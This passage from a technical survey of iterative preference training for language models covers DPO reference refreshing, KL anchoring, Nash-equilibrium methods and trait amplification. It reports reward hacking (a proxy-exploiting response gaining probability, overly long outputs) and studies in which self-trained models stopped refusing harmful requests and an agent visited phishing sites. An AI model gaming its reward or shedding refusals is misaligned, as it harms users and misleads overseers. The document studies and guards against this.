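Some methods try to detect bad labels without outside help. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) attributes fading gains in models of about 7 billion parameters to labeling bias that accumulates over rounds. Its method ranks each set of responses with both the current model and the previous round's model. If the two agree at a rate a, the loss treats the label as correct with probability a and reversed with probability 1 − a. This gives the DPO margin a finite target, log(a/(1 − a)), which is 1.4 at 80 percent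 agreement and zero at 50 percent, where the labels have no effect.

Checking whether successive models agree can expose unstable judgments, but the models may agree because they share a bias. In the idealized version of DICE, the model in every round ranks responses in the same order, so successive models always agree and the check never reduces a label's weight.

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter filter, training only on pairs where all of a model's internal judges agree. These judges include the model's implicit reward and judging prompts that vary in wording and response order. They tend to favor longer responses, so the method also needs a separate correction for length.

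### When a seeded trait grows

Researchers can test amplification directly by planting a trait in a model and following it across rounds. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) did this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. Their DPO experiments used four traits: "bliss" (a mystical, effusive tone), "lucky" (superstitious optimism), misanthropy, and misalignment in the form of risky financial advice.

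The first cycle used 100 examples of the trait as chosen responses and the initial model's responses as rejected ones. In each later cycle, the latest model wrote the chosen responses and the initial model wrote the rejected ones. The labels were fixed to represent users who always prefer the newer model, so the model never judged any responses. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trait from 1 to 100 on twelve everyday prompts, such as a request for help with making friends.

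When each cycle started from the previous cycle's model and used it as the reference, bliss grew strongly and lucky grew in many settings, sometimes to an extreme level. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all. Growth also occurred when the rejected responses came from the model two cycles back, so they did not have to come from the initial model.

The team tried values of β from 0.025 to 0.4 and between 40 and 160 pairs per cycle. The trait grew across a wide range of settings, though how much it grew varied with β. In the lucky runs, coherence fell sharply only when a small β was combined with many pairs (0.025 with 120 or 160 pairs, and 0.05 with 160). In the other runs where the trait grew, the judge still rated the responses as fairly coherent, and the variety of plausible next words increased, so these models were not simply sharpening toward one response. However,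 sentences could become very short, which the coherence score largely failed to reflect.

The trait's growth mostly disappeared when every cycle restarted from the initial model. The exception was training with a constant learning rate on a large dataset, where the trait stopped growing after the second cycle. Roe and colleagues recommend restarting as a defense, but a restart resets both the starting weights and the reference, so the experiment does not show which one matters.

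The exact solution suggests that the starting weights matter a great deal. If the chosen responses come from π_t and the rejected ones from π0, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward equals log(π_t/π0), apart from a constant. Let d_t be log(π_t/π0), which measures how far the policy has moved toward the trait. Then, again apart from a constant,

- with π_t as the reference, d_{t+1} = (1 + 1/β)·d_t;
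- with π0 as the reference, d_{t+1} = d_t/β.

The second rule also predicts that the trait will grow, by a factor of 2.5 to 40 per cycle, for every β the team tried. The trait did not grow this way in the restarted runs, probably because they stopped long before reaching their targets. With a batch size of 2, a cycle of 160 pairs has only 80 updates, and the next restart discards them. Keeping π0 as the reference but continuing from the latest weights would separate the two effects, and on this analysis the trait could still grow.

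The team found no significant amplification when it repeatedly trained one model on its own documents without a preference contrast. Of 270 runs that instead restarted each cycle and imitated the previous model's documents, 12 met the team's threshold for amplification, a rise of at least 15 points by the fourth cycle or later. A self-judge that consistently prefers a trait could supply that contrast, but this experiment does not show how often self-judges do so.

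### Correct answers and refusals

Reports of improvement and of amplification are compatible because self-labeling strengthens preferences the model already has, which helps where those preferences are right and hurts where they are wrong. The chat benchmarks in these studies rely on language-model judges, which may share the labeler's preferences, so tests with an independent standard are more informative.

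*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied ordinary self-rewarding to a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 57.1 percent after supervised training, then 58.7, 58.5 and 55.8 percent in the next three rounds. The final drop is weak evidence of decay because it comes from two small competition sets, where the model answered about six fewer questions correctly. On the four larger benchmarks, accuracy was about the same at the end as at the start.

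In the team's own method, the model compares individual reasoning steps instead of scoring whole solutions. Average accuracy rose from 55.9 to 60.6 percent, but by only 1.3 points on the four larger benchmarks. Better judgments seem to make self-labeling more useful, though these gains are much smaller than those on chat benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues likewise found little improvement in mathematics and logical reasoning, and concluded that their method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

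The evidence on refusals is more worrying, although it comes from self-training on tasks rather than from self-judged preference pairs. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested Qwen2.5 models before and after training with Absolute-Zero, in which one model both invents and solves coding problems. After training, all the models gave safe responses to harmful requests less often, and the coding models refused fewer requests for risky code. The team also trained two 7-billion-parameter models with this method for 200 steps, measuring safety every 10 steps, and the rate of safe responses trended downward throughout.

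A computer-use agent trained on tasks chosen to target its own failures also lost safe behavior. It began carrying out harmful instructions that it had refused before training, and it stopped avoiding phishing websites.

These comparisons do not separate the effect of self-generated tasks from the effect of further training without safety examples, which alone might have weakened refusals. Self-judged preference training could also weaken refusals if neither the prompts nor the scoring criteria cover safety. A team would then need to test refusals after every round, using a fixed set of harmful requests and a judge outside the training loop, because the model's own scores might keep rising as refusals disappear.

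## Keeping a fixed regularization target while the proximal center moves

Refreshing the reference lets each update start from the latest policy, but it also removes the penalty for the distance the policy has already moved. A method can keep the steps small and retain that penalty by penalizing departure from both the latest policy, which serves as the proximal center, and the original checkpoint π0, which remains the regularization target. This bounds the total tilt away from π0, regardless of the number of rounds.

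### Two penalties and a ceiling

Give π0 a share a of the penalty, between 0 and 1, and the latest policy π_t the rest. Each round then maximizes

E[r(x,y)] − β·[ a·KL(π ‖ π0) + (1 − a)·KL(π ‖ π_t) ].

Apart from a constant, the two KL terms equal a single penalty toward the policy proportional to π0^a·π_t^(1−a). This policy is a *geometric mixture*, which averages log-probabilities instead of probabilities. The exact solution is its exponential tilt:

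π_{t+1} ∝ π0^a·π_t^(1−a)·exp(r/β).

Training starts from π0, so every later policy has the form π0·exp(c_t·r/β), renormalized, with c_0 = 0. Substituting this into the update gives c_{t+1} = (1 − a)·c_t + 1, and therefore

c_t = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … + (1 − a)^(t−1) = [1 − (1 − a)^t]/a.

This geometric series converges to 1/a, so the policy converges to π0·exp(r/(aβ)), renormalized. This limit is also the exact solution of an ordinary penalized problem with reference π0 and coefficient aβ. The value of c_t grows without bound only when a = 0, where the method takes pure proximal steps.

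The table gives the probability of C, the response that exploits the proxy, in the three-response example at β = 1.

| Rounds | a = 0 (reference refreshed) | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 (reference fixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 12.3% | 8.6% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 58.6% | 34.5% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 87.0% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Limit | 100% | 99.6% | 3.2% | 0.6% |

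With a = 0.5, the drift stops at the equivalent of two full refreshes, and expected harm levels off at 3.2, about five times its value under a fixed reference. With a = 0.1, the drift also stops, but only at the equivalent of ten full refreshes, so the limit offers almost no protection.

A team that already penalizes departure from π0 can add a proximal term without changing where training ends. If the coefficients are λ for π0 and κ for the latest policy, then β = λ + κ and a = λ/(λ + κ), so aβ = λ for any κ. With λ = κ = 1, C again ends at 0.6 percent, and each round closes half of the remaining gap in log-probabilities. If the team instead splits its existing coefficient of 1 equally between the two terms, the ceiling doubles and C ends at 3.2 percent.

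The fixed term also makes old mistakes fade. When the team corrected C's score to 0 after three rounds in the earlier example, with a full refresh each round, C needed six more rounds to fall below its starting probability. With a = 0.5, C's accumulated score halves every round, so three rounds are enough. Fitting errors shrink by the same factor, so if no round adds an error larger than E to any log-probability, their total effect on it never exceeds E/a, apart from normalization.

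### Preferences that no score can express

The derivation above assumes that each response has a fixed reward, but preferences pooled from many people may not fit any such reward. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three people and three responses. One person ranks the responses 3, 1, 2 from best to worst, another 2, 3, 1, and the third 1, 2, 3. Each ranking is consistent, yet two of the three people prefer response 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1, a cycle that Bradley–Terry scores cannot represent.

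Munos and colleagues therefore drop the score and work with P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. They treat training as a game in which two players each choose a policy. Both policies respond to the same prompt, and each player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its policy's response. At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain by switching to another policy. Because the game is symmetric, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy. In the three-person example, the equilibrium policy gives each response a probability of one third.

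The *regularized preference game* adds a KL penalty for each player:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ·KL(π ‖ π0) + τ·KL(π′ ‖ π0).

Munos and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium, π*. Since π* is the best reply to itself, it solves an ordinary penalized problem in which the reward is the win rate against π*:

π* ∝ π0·exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ).

Here τ plays the role of β, and π0 is the only reference. The game also limits how far π* can be from π0. The payoff of π0 against π* is P(π0 ≻ π*) + τ·KL(π* ‖ π0), which cannot exceed ½ at an equilibrium. KL(π* ‖ π0) is therefore at most 1/(2τ), or 5 nats at τ = 0.1.

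When preferences do follow a score, the game gives much the same answer as a reward. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, show that the equilibrium is exactly an exponential tilt of π0 when the payoff separates into one term for each response. Bradley–Terry preferences meet this condition if the payoff is the log-odds of winning. If the payoff is the win rate instead, high scores count for slightly less, because a win rate cannot exceed 1. In the three-response example with τ = 0.25 (roughly equivalent to β = 1), C ends at 0.4 percent instead of 0.6 percent.

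The game removes an assumption about the form of preferences, but it does not correct wrong preferences. If the labelers or the preference model favor C over every alternative, C has the highest win rate against any opponent, and it dominates when τ is small enough.

### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues' algorithm for finding π*, Nash-MD, takes mirror-descent steps from a point between the latest policy and π0. With step size η, each round begins by forming the geometric mixture

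π_t^μ ∝ π_t^(1−ητ)·π0^(ητ).

The superscript μ is the paper's symbol for the reference policy. The mixture then serves as both the proximal center and the opponent:

π_{t+1} = the policy that maximizes η·P(π ≻ π_t^μ) − KL(π ‖ π_t^μ),

which has the exact solution

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t^μ·exp(η·P(y ≻ π_t^μ)).

This is the two-penalty update with a = ητ, β = 1/η, and the win rate against the mixture in place of the reward. The product aβ equals τ, so it does not depend on the step size η. A larger η moves the policy further toward responses that win, but it also strengthens the pull toward π0 in the same proportion.

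The geometric series alone does not prove that the policy converges, because the opponent changes every round and the win rates change with it. Munos and colleagues' proof instead follows the divergence from the equilibrium, KL(π* ‖ π_t), through one round:

1. Forming the mixture multiplies this divergence by at most 1 − ητ, but adds up to ητ·[KL(π* ‖ π0) − KL(π_t^μ ‖ π0)].
2. The mirror-descent step adds at most η·[½ − P(π* ≻ π_t^μ)] + 2η².
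3. Apart from 2η², the added terms sum to η·[½ − P_τ(π* ≻ π_t^μ)]. This is never positive, because π* has a payoff of at least ½ against every opponent in the regularized game.

What remains is

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ)·KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η².

The proof also shows why the opponent is the mixture rather than the latest policy. The KL terms in step 1 involve the mixture, so they combine neatly with a win rate only if it is also measured against the mixture.

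With step sizes that shrink as 2/(τ(t + 2)), the divergence after T rounds is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This is *last-iterate* convergence, meaning that the latest policy approaches π*, so developers do not have to store and average the earlier ones. When τ is small, the bound takes many rounds to become useful. At τ = 0.1, the bound is 800/(T + 1) nats, but π0 is already at most 5 nats away, so the bound adds no information for about 160 rounds.

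The equilibrium depends on τ, π0 and the preferences, and η affects how quickly Nash-MD reaches it. But the theorem guarantees exact convergence only if η shrinks. With a constant η, the inequality only guarantees that the policy gets within 2η/τ nats of π*, because the opponent remains a mixture that is slightly closer to π0 than the policy is.

### Playing against the latest policy

Online mirror descent, the standard method for such games, uses the same KL penalty toward the mixture but takes the latest policy as the opponent. Its update is

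π_{t+1} ∝ π_t^(1−ητ)·π0^(ητ)·exp(η·P(y ≻ π_t)).

If the policy stops changing under this update, it has reached π* exactly, even with a constant η. However, the usual theory guarantees convergence only for the average of all the policies, and the latest policy may circle the equilibrium.

For the regularized game, the latest policy does converge. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) proved this for whole conversations, again with shrinking steps. It also showed that if a fixed learned reward replaces the win rate, the same update converges to the ordinary KL-penalized optimum, as the geometric series predicts. The paper's bound has the same 1/T form as Nash-MD's, but it contains the logarithm of the smallest probability that π0 gives any possible action. Long responses can have extremely small probabilities, so the guarantee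 is much weaker, although training may not be slower.

Koriyama and Liang give a faster rate for a related update with both penalties. The divergence shrinks by a constant factor each round if the step is small enough, and the step must be smaller the further the payoffs are from fitting a score. They also give a condition under which the proximal term is unnecessary, which amounts to τ > 1/6 in the three-person cycle. With a much smaller τ and no proximal term, a policy that mostly gives response 1 would switch to 3, then to 2, then back to 1, because each beats the one before. The proximal term prevents these swings, and the penalty toward π0 determines the equilibrium.

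### INPO

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, turned online mirror descent into a loss, INPO, that resembles DPO. For each pair of responses, let

h(y,y′) = log[π(y)/π(y′)] − a·log[π0(y)/π0(y′)] − (1 − a)·log[π_t(y)/π_t(y′)],

with a = ητ. In the exact update, h equals η times the difference between the two responses' win rates against π_t. The normalizing factor cancels, as it does in DPO. Estimating those win rates would take many comparisons per response, but Zhang and colleagues proved that minimizing the average of

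(h(y_w,y_l) − η/2)²

gives the same policy when π_t generates both responses. One judgment per pair is then enough. (The paper's own η is the inverse of the step size used here.)

INPO uses two anchors for separate purposes, π_t for stable updates and π0 for avoiding reward hacking. After three iterations on a Llama 3 8B model, it had a length-controlled win rate of 42.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.5 percent for iterative DPO using the same preference model as the labeler. The training pairs were the best and worst of eight responses, which departs from the sampling that the proof requires.

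Removing the π0 term lowered INPO's score from 42.6 to 41.6 percent with the preference model, and from 37.6 to 35.4 percent with a Bradley–Terry reward model. These small drops are consistent with a useful fixed target, but three iterations are too few to test the ceiling. INPO's settings correspond to a step size of 200, τ = 0.0017 and a = 1/3. If win rates stayed constant and every round were exact, after three rounds the win rate's multiplier would be 422 with the π0 term and 600 without it.

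At these settings, the limit on divergence from π0, 1/(2τ), is also very high, at 300 nats. If one response wins 10 percentage points more often than another, the ratio of their probabilities at the equilibrium can be e^60 times what it was under π0. INPO keeps the original penalty in its objective, but at this strength the policy's distance from π0 probably depends more on when training stops than on the penalty.

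### Approximating the mixture

Nash-MD needs an opponent that samples from a geometric mixture of two language models. The exact mixture needs a normalizing factor over all possible responses, so Munos and colleagues approximate the mixture one token at a time, averaging the two models' logits (the scores that determine next-token probabilities) and sampling from the result.

The token-by-token approximation can differ substantially from the exact mixture. Suppose two models each begin a response with "yes" or "no" with equal probability and have identical distributions over what follows "yes". After "no", there are two possible continuations. One model gives the first a probability of 99 percent, and the other gives the second a probability of 99 percent. The exact mixture, with equal weights, starts with "yes" 83 percent of the time because it gives less probability to openings after which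 the models differ. The approximation starts with "yes" 50 percent of the time. Munos and colleagues left the effect of this difference to future work.

Their version for language models also simplifies the update by dropping the penalty for diverging from the latest policy. It follows a policy gradient that rewards wins against the mixture and penalizes divergence from π0. Shani and colleagues make the same simplification, arguing that the π0 penalty already stabilizes training, though they expect a proximal term would help. Both implementations therefore keep the fixed regularization target but omit the moving center used in the theory.

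The mixture still matters as an opponent. In Munos and colleagues' summarization experiments, a weight of 0 on π0 means playing against the latest policy, and a weight of 1 means playing against π0 alone. With PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, as the judge, the policy trained with a weight of 0.125 won 59 percent of comparisons against the policy trained with a weight of 0, and 84 percent against the one trained with a weight of 1. A weight of 0.75 won only 31 percent against a weight of 0. Shani and colleagues also found a modest advantage for the mixture, which won 56 percent of comparisons in simulated lessons between a teacher and a student. They suggest that a more varied opponent gives more informative feedback. All of these policies were trained with the penalty toward π0, so the results compare opponents and don't test the value of a fixed target.

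### Dual-regularized Advantage Regression

He and colleagues apply the two-penalty update to ordinary rewards because of the objection described earlier, that the region satisfying both the KL penalty and the clipping shrinks during training. They argue that training then cannot reach high-reward policies outside this region.

A policy can move far from π0 if the reward is high enough, so this argument is wrong to treat the KL penalty as a hard boundary. With exact steps, limiting each update slows the approach to the penalized optimum but doesn't move that optimum. When the reward is a proxy, the penalty is also meant to discourage high-reward policies far from π0. The overlap may still be a practical problem if it stops training early.

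The team tested the idea by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on a helpfulness task with ordinary PPO and with two variants that penalize divergence from both policies. Qwen2-72B-Instruct supplied the training rewards and also judged the results on 1,000 test prompts. The last column shows the strength of the regularization toward π0, calculated by multiplying the coefficients in the paper's appendix.

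| Method | Win rate over π0 | Share on π0 (a) | β | Effective penalty toward π0 (aβ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 80.9% | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Dual-penalty PPO | 88.4% | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Dual-penalty PPO with clipping | 90.4% | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The dual-penalty runs had a penalty toward π0 that was three to five times weaker, so their win rates may be higher because they could move further from π0. The team's search for PPO's coefficient included 0.01, close to the last row's 0.009, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But the variants also used a learning rate three times as high and took one pass over each batch instead of four. A fair test would match aβ and the optimizer settings, then compare quality at equal divergence from π0.

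The team's main method, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), replaces the policy gradient with weighted imitation. The latest policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the model trains to imitate each one with weight

(π0(y|x)/π_t(y|x))^a·exp(A(x,y)/β).

Here, the advantage A is the response's reward minus the average reward for the prompt. The first factor reduces the weight of responses that have become more likely than under π0, and the second raises the weight of those that score well. DAR caps the product at 20 to keep training stable.

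With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, DAR averaged a 92.4 percent win rate over π0 on three tasks, compared with 85.2 percent for GRPO. Most of the gap came from summarization (98.3 against 83.0 percent), and the two methods were nearly equal on harmlessness (85.8 against 85.5). These results show that DAR learns effectively from its reward. It is less clear whether it does so at a smaller distance from π0, because its plots of reward against KL use the weighted combination of the two penalties. With a = 0.1 and small steps, this combined value is at most about a tenth of the divergence from π0.

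The best evidence for keeping π0 in the objective comes from varying a. As the team lowered a, scores rose and responses grew longer. At a = 0, where only the moving center remained, responses became unnecessarily long and 8 percent lacked an end-of-sequence token. The team describes this as reward hacking.

### What has to stay fixed

The ceiling of 1/(aβ) holds only if the product aβ stays constant during training. Some schedules lower β to speed up learning, and if a does not increase to compensate, the ceiling rises. In the example with a = 0.5, halving β doubles the ceiling and lets C rise from 3.2 to 32 percent. In Nash-MD and INPO, a team can change the step size η as long as it keeps τ fixed and recalculates a = ητ.

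π0 also has to remain the same checkpoint, including across separate training runs. If a second run with the same settings uses the first run's final policy as its π0, it also brings C to 32 percent.

The scale of the reward matters as much as the coefficients, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Many methods, including DAR, divide advantages by their standard deviation in the current batch, so the scale shifts as the policy changes. In the example, dividing by the standard deviation of this prompt's rewards would put C at 16 percent instead of 3.2 percent at the ceiling for a = 0.5 and β = 1. A team that wants a known ceiling could compute the divisor once from π0's responses and keep it fixed.

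The training objective must also include the penalty toward π0. Using π0 to generate some responses, or mixing it into the opponent, changes the data but does not by itself limit the tilt. The reference must combine the two policies afresh each round, without reducing π0's weight. If a running average includes π0 only at the start, π0's influence fades over time, as it does with the soft refresh.

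## Refreshing the reference to reach an unregularized Nash equilibrium

Nash-MD and INPO penalize deviation from π0, so their target is the equilibrium of a penalized game. Some researchers refresh the reference to remove that penalty's influence. They want the equilibrium of the preference game itself, because that policy wins at least 50 percent of comparisons against every other policy. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) calls this property *robust alignment*.

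### Why plain updates spiral outward

The simplest way to drop π0 is to use the latest policy as both the reference and the opponent. With step size η = 1/β, an exact round gives

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t·exp(η·P(y ≻ π_t)).

This is the *multiplicative weights update*, the same repeated tilt that maximizes a fixed reward, except that the reward here is a win rate that changes whenever the opponent changes.

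The table shows this update with η = 6 on the earlier three-person cycle, in which response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1. The equilibrium gives each response probability one third, and the starting policy favors response 1.

| Round | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Best reply and its win rate | KL(π* ‖ π_t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 3, with 54% | 0.06 |
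| 4 | 21.1% | 18.2% | 60.7% | 2, with 57% | 0.15 |
| 9 | 14.2% | 75.5% | 10.3% | 1, with 61% | 0.40 |
| 14 | 86.9% | 6.6% | 6.5% | 3, with 63% | 0.76 |

The policy shifts toward whichever response beats the one it currently makes most likely, and each swing is wider than the last. Let Z_t be the average of exp(η·P(y ≻ π_t)) over the policy's own responses. Every policy wins exactly half the time against the equilibrium π*, so one round changes KL(π* ‖ π_t) by log Z_t − η/2. The policy's average win rate against itself is also one half, and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so Z_t is at least exp(η/2). The change is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when every response wins equally often against π_t. A smaller η slows the movement away from the equilibrium but cannot reverse it.

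Game theorists knew of this problem before anyone applied such updates to language models. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes earlier proofs that these updates drift toward extreme strategies even when the equilibrium mixes all the available strategies. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) found that a stochastic version concentrates around deterministic strategies. A language model that behaved this way would favor one kind of response at a time, and the kind it favored at release would depend on when training stopped.

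Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), a 2024 method, guarantees convergence to the equilibrium only for the average of all its policies. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented its practical version, which runs DPO and resets the reference to the latest policy in each iteration. They point out that this version returns a single checkpoint and that the guarantee does not apply to it. This version still raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o from 31.7 to 45.3 percent in three iterations. GPT-4o both labeled the training data and judged the result, so some of the gain may reflect its preference for models trained on its own output.

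### What the penalized equilibrium gives up

A fixed penalty toward π0 can stop the spiral, but it moves the equilibrium. Let π_τ be the equilibrium of the regularized game with penalty τ. No policy can have a payoff above one half against π_τ, and rearranging that condition gives, for any rival π,

P(π ≻ π_τ) ≤ ½ + τ·[KL(π ‖ π0) − KL(π_τ ‖ π0)].

So π_τ is still guaranteed a win rate of at least 50 percent against any policy that is no further from π0 than π_τ is.

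Liu and colleagues illustrate the shift with a game of three responses. People prefer b to a and c to b 90 percent of the time, and a to c 80 percent of the time. In the unpenalized equilibrium, the probabilities of a, b and c are 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. With τ = 0.1 and a starting policy of 20, 50 and 30 percent, the regularized equilibrium is about 27.5, 28 and 44.5 percent. A policy that always answers c beats this regularized equilibrium 53 percent of the time.

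The loss can be much larger. In the running example, a policy that always answers C would win 85 percent of comparisons against the regularized equilibrium at τ = 0.25, which answers C only 0.4 percent of the time.

### COMAL

COMAL (Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm) solves the regularized game with the current reference, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats. Any solver can be used for the regularized game, and τ does not have to shrink. In effect, COMAL refreshes the reference when the policy stops improving, which happens once the policy reaches the regularized equilibrium.

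Each solution is the best reply to itself, so an exact round gives

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t·exp(P(y ≻ π_{t+1})/τ).

The only difference from the plain update is that the win rate is measured against the new policy instead of the old one. This is enough to reverse the spiral. Writing out the log-ratios for any equilibrium π* of the original game gives

KL(π* ‖ π_t) − KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) = [P(π* ≻ π_{t+1}) − ½]/τ + KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t).

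The first term on the right cannot be negative, because π* wins at least half the time against every policy. The divergence from the equilibrium therefore never rises, and it falls by at least the distance the policy moves. In the three-person cycle, with 1/τ = 6 and the same start as before, one COMAL round lowers the divergence from 0.057 to 0.044, while one plain update raises it to 0.072.

The distances moved in all rounds add up to at most KL(π* ‖ π0), so the steps must shrink toward zero. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that the latest policy converges to an equilibrium. A second theorem allows inexact solutions if the error in round t shrinks at least as fast as 1/t⁴.

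Both theorems assume that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response π0 can produce. Any response with positive probability at an equilibrium must win exactly half the time against that equilibrium. A language model gives some probability to almost any string, so the assumption requires even gibberish to win half its comparisons against the equilibrium policy. Liu and colleagues nevertheless call the assumption mild, and it is weaker than the bounded log-ratios that earlier papers assumed. The convergence proof needs this assumption, but the inequality above does not.

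In the three-response game, mirror descent moved away from the equilibrium, and iterative DPO jumped between policies that each gave a single response almost every time. INPO settled at the displaced equilibrium, and only COMAL reached the original one. The run had 200 refreshes, with 25 inner updates between consecutive refreshes.

The language-model experiment was a much smaller test of refreshing. The team fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B and then trained it on about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, split into six parts, one per iteration. The model wrote five responses to each prompt, and an 8-billion-parameter preference model, Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B, picked the best and worst. Training lasted up to 42 iterations, or seven passes through the prompts. COMAL shared its first 12 iterations with an INPO run at β = 0.002. The team then replaced the reference and raised β to 0.01.

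The table shows COMAL's win rates on AlpacaEval prompts. IPO is similar to DPO but uses a squared-error loss, and its iterative version does not penalize divergence from a fixed reference.

| Opponent | Best checkpoint of each | Last checkpoint of each |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| DPO | 70.6% | 67.8% |
| IPO | 68.8% | 65.1% |
| Iterative IPO | 55.9% | 54.5% |
| INPO, β = 0.01 | 55.2% | 58.4% |
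| INPO, β = 0.002 | 51.3% | 56.8% |

INPO's win rates began to fall after the fifth pass, while COMAL's kept improving until the sixth. COMAL's clearest advantage is therefore stability late in training. Its 1.3-point margin over the best INPO checkpoint on 805 prompts is within sampling error. The refresh also coincided with a fivefold increase in β, and no run raised β at that point while keeping the old reference, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

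Beating six opponents also falls far short of beating every policy. The same preference model labeled the training data and judged these comparisons. The team chose this deliberately to test how well each method optimizes a given preference model, so the results don't show whether people would agree with its judgments.

### Magnetic Preference Optimization

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same equilibrium with a similar method. It penalizes departure from both the latest policy and a reference called the *magnet*. While the magnet stays fixed, this is the two-penalty update that keeps π0 as a regularization target. If η is small enough, each step multiplies a bound on the divergence from the regularized equilibrium by 1/(1 + ηα), where α is the weight on the magnet penalty.

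The magnet then moves to the solution, and the process repeats. Wang and colleagues prove that each move brings the magnet strictly closer to the nearest equilibrium of the original game, unless it is already at one. A stronger pull makes each inner problem faster to solve but displaces its solution more, and moving the magnet is meant to remove that displacement.

It is hard to tell when a language model has solved the inner game, so the practical version moves the magnet after a fixed number of steps. To save memory, it also uses the magnet as the opponent. This changes the method more than it may appear to. With a fixed opponent, the exact result of each period is

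π ∝ π_ref·exp(P(y ≻ π_ref)/α),

which is one plain multiplicative update. If each period ran to convergence, the practical version would spiral outward in a cyclic game, just as the plain update does. Three or four refreshes are probably too few for this to matter, but the convergence theorem does not describe the algorithm the team ran.

The experiments nevertheless show that a moving reference can improve safety when the preference model rewards safety. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts about harmful behavior and scored its responses with a separate cost model, where lower is safer. On one dataset, the average cost fell from 6.37 to −3.76, −8.96 and then −11.38 over three rounds. A run on the same number of prompts without self-play reached only −4.18. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the final model beat the supervised one 79.5 percent of the time and lost 9.6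 percent of the time.

Keeping the reference fixed throughout gave worse results, which Wang and colleagues take as confirmation that a fixed reference leads only to the regularized equilibrium. But a fixed reference also limits how far the policy can move in a given time, so the comparison doesn't show that either run was near an equilibrium. General ability barely changed in a separate test on Llama 3 8B, where the average over six benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 34.0 percent in four rounds.

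### When one response beats all the others

A *Condorcet winner* is a response that a majority prefers to each alternative. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if one exists, the only equilibrium gives it all the probability. Bradley–Terry preferences with a single highest-scoring response always have a Condorcet winner, so the unpenalized equilibrium is the policy that maximizes the reward. According to *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025), the result still holds if the payoff is replaced by any function of the win rate that gives every losing response a lower payoff than a tie and every winning response at least the payoff of a tie.

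This case violates COMAL's support assumption, because the only equilibrium gives every other response a probability of zero. COMAL converges anyway. If y* is the winner, KL(π* ‖ π_t) is just −log π_t(y*), and the earlier equation becomes

log π_{t+1}(y*) − log π_t(y*) = [P(y* ≻ π_{t+1}) − ½]/τ + KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t).

Suppose y* beats every alternative with probability at least ½ + m. Then its log-probability rises by at least m·(1 − π_{t+1}(y*))/τ each round. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the total rise is at most log(1/π0(y*)), so 1 − π_t(y*) must shrink to zero.

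In the running example at τ = 0.25, C's probability is 6 percent after three rounds, 33 percent after five and 98 percent after ten. It rises more slowly than with a fixed reward at β = 1 because win rates level off near 100 percent. As before, C's rarity under π0 only delays the outcome.

Many preferences may have no Condorcet winner. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the equilibrium is then mixed even without a KL penalty, so the policy keeps some variety. But when the equilibrium is unique, π0 does not affect the proportions. In the game from Liu and colleagues, response c would end with a probability of 36 percent even if its probability under π0 were one in a million.

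### Distortion or protection

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier methods added the KL penalty to stabilize training, and that doing so gives up the 50 percent guarantee. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps both anchors in its method for image generators, as INPO does and for the same reasons.

The two sides could agree on all the mathematics and still disagree about how far to trust the preference model. If the preference model is right about C, the 85 percent win rate for always answering C is a failure of robust alignment. If C does 100 units of unobserved harm, the penalty prevents that harm by keeping the policy from giving that answer. The guarantee covers only comparisons by the preference model used in training, often called the *oracle*, and not those by people who have information the model lacks.

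Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, worked out how much an imperfect oracle can cost. Their method draws N responses from a base policy and solves the unpenalized game among them, without training. They measure the result by its *duality gap* under true preferences, which is twice the amount by which the best rival's win rate exceeds one half. With enough samples, the gap is at most

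3·ε·C_uni.

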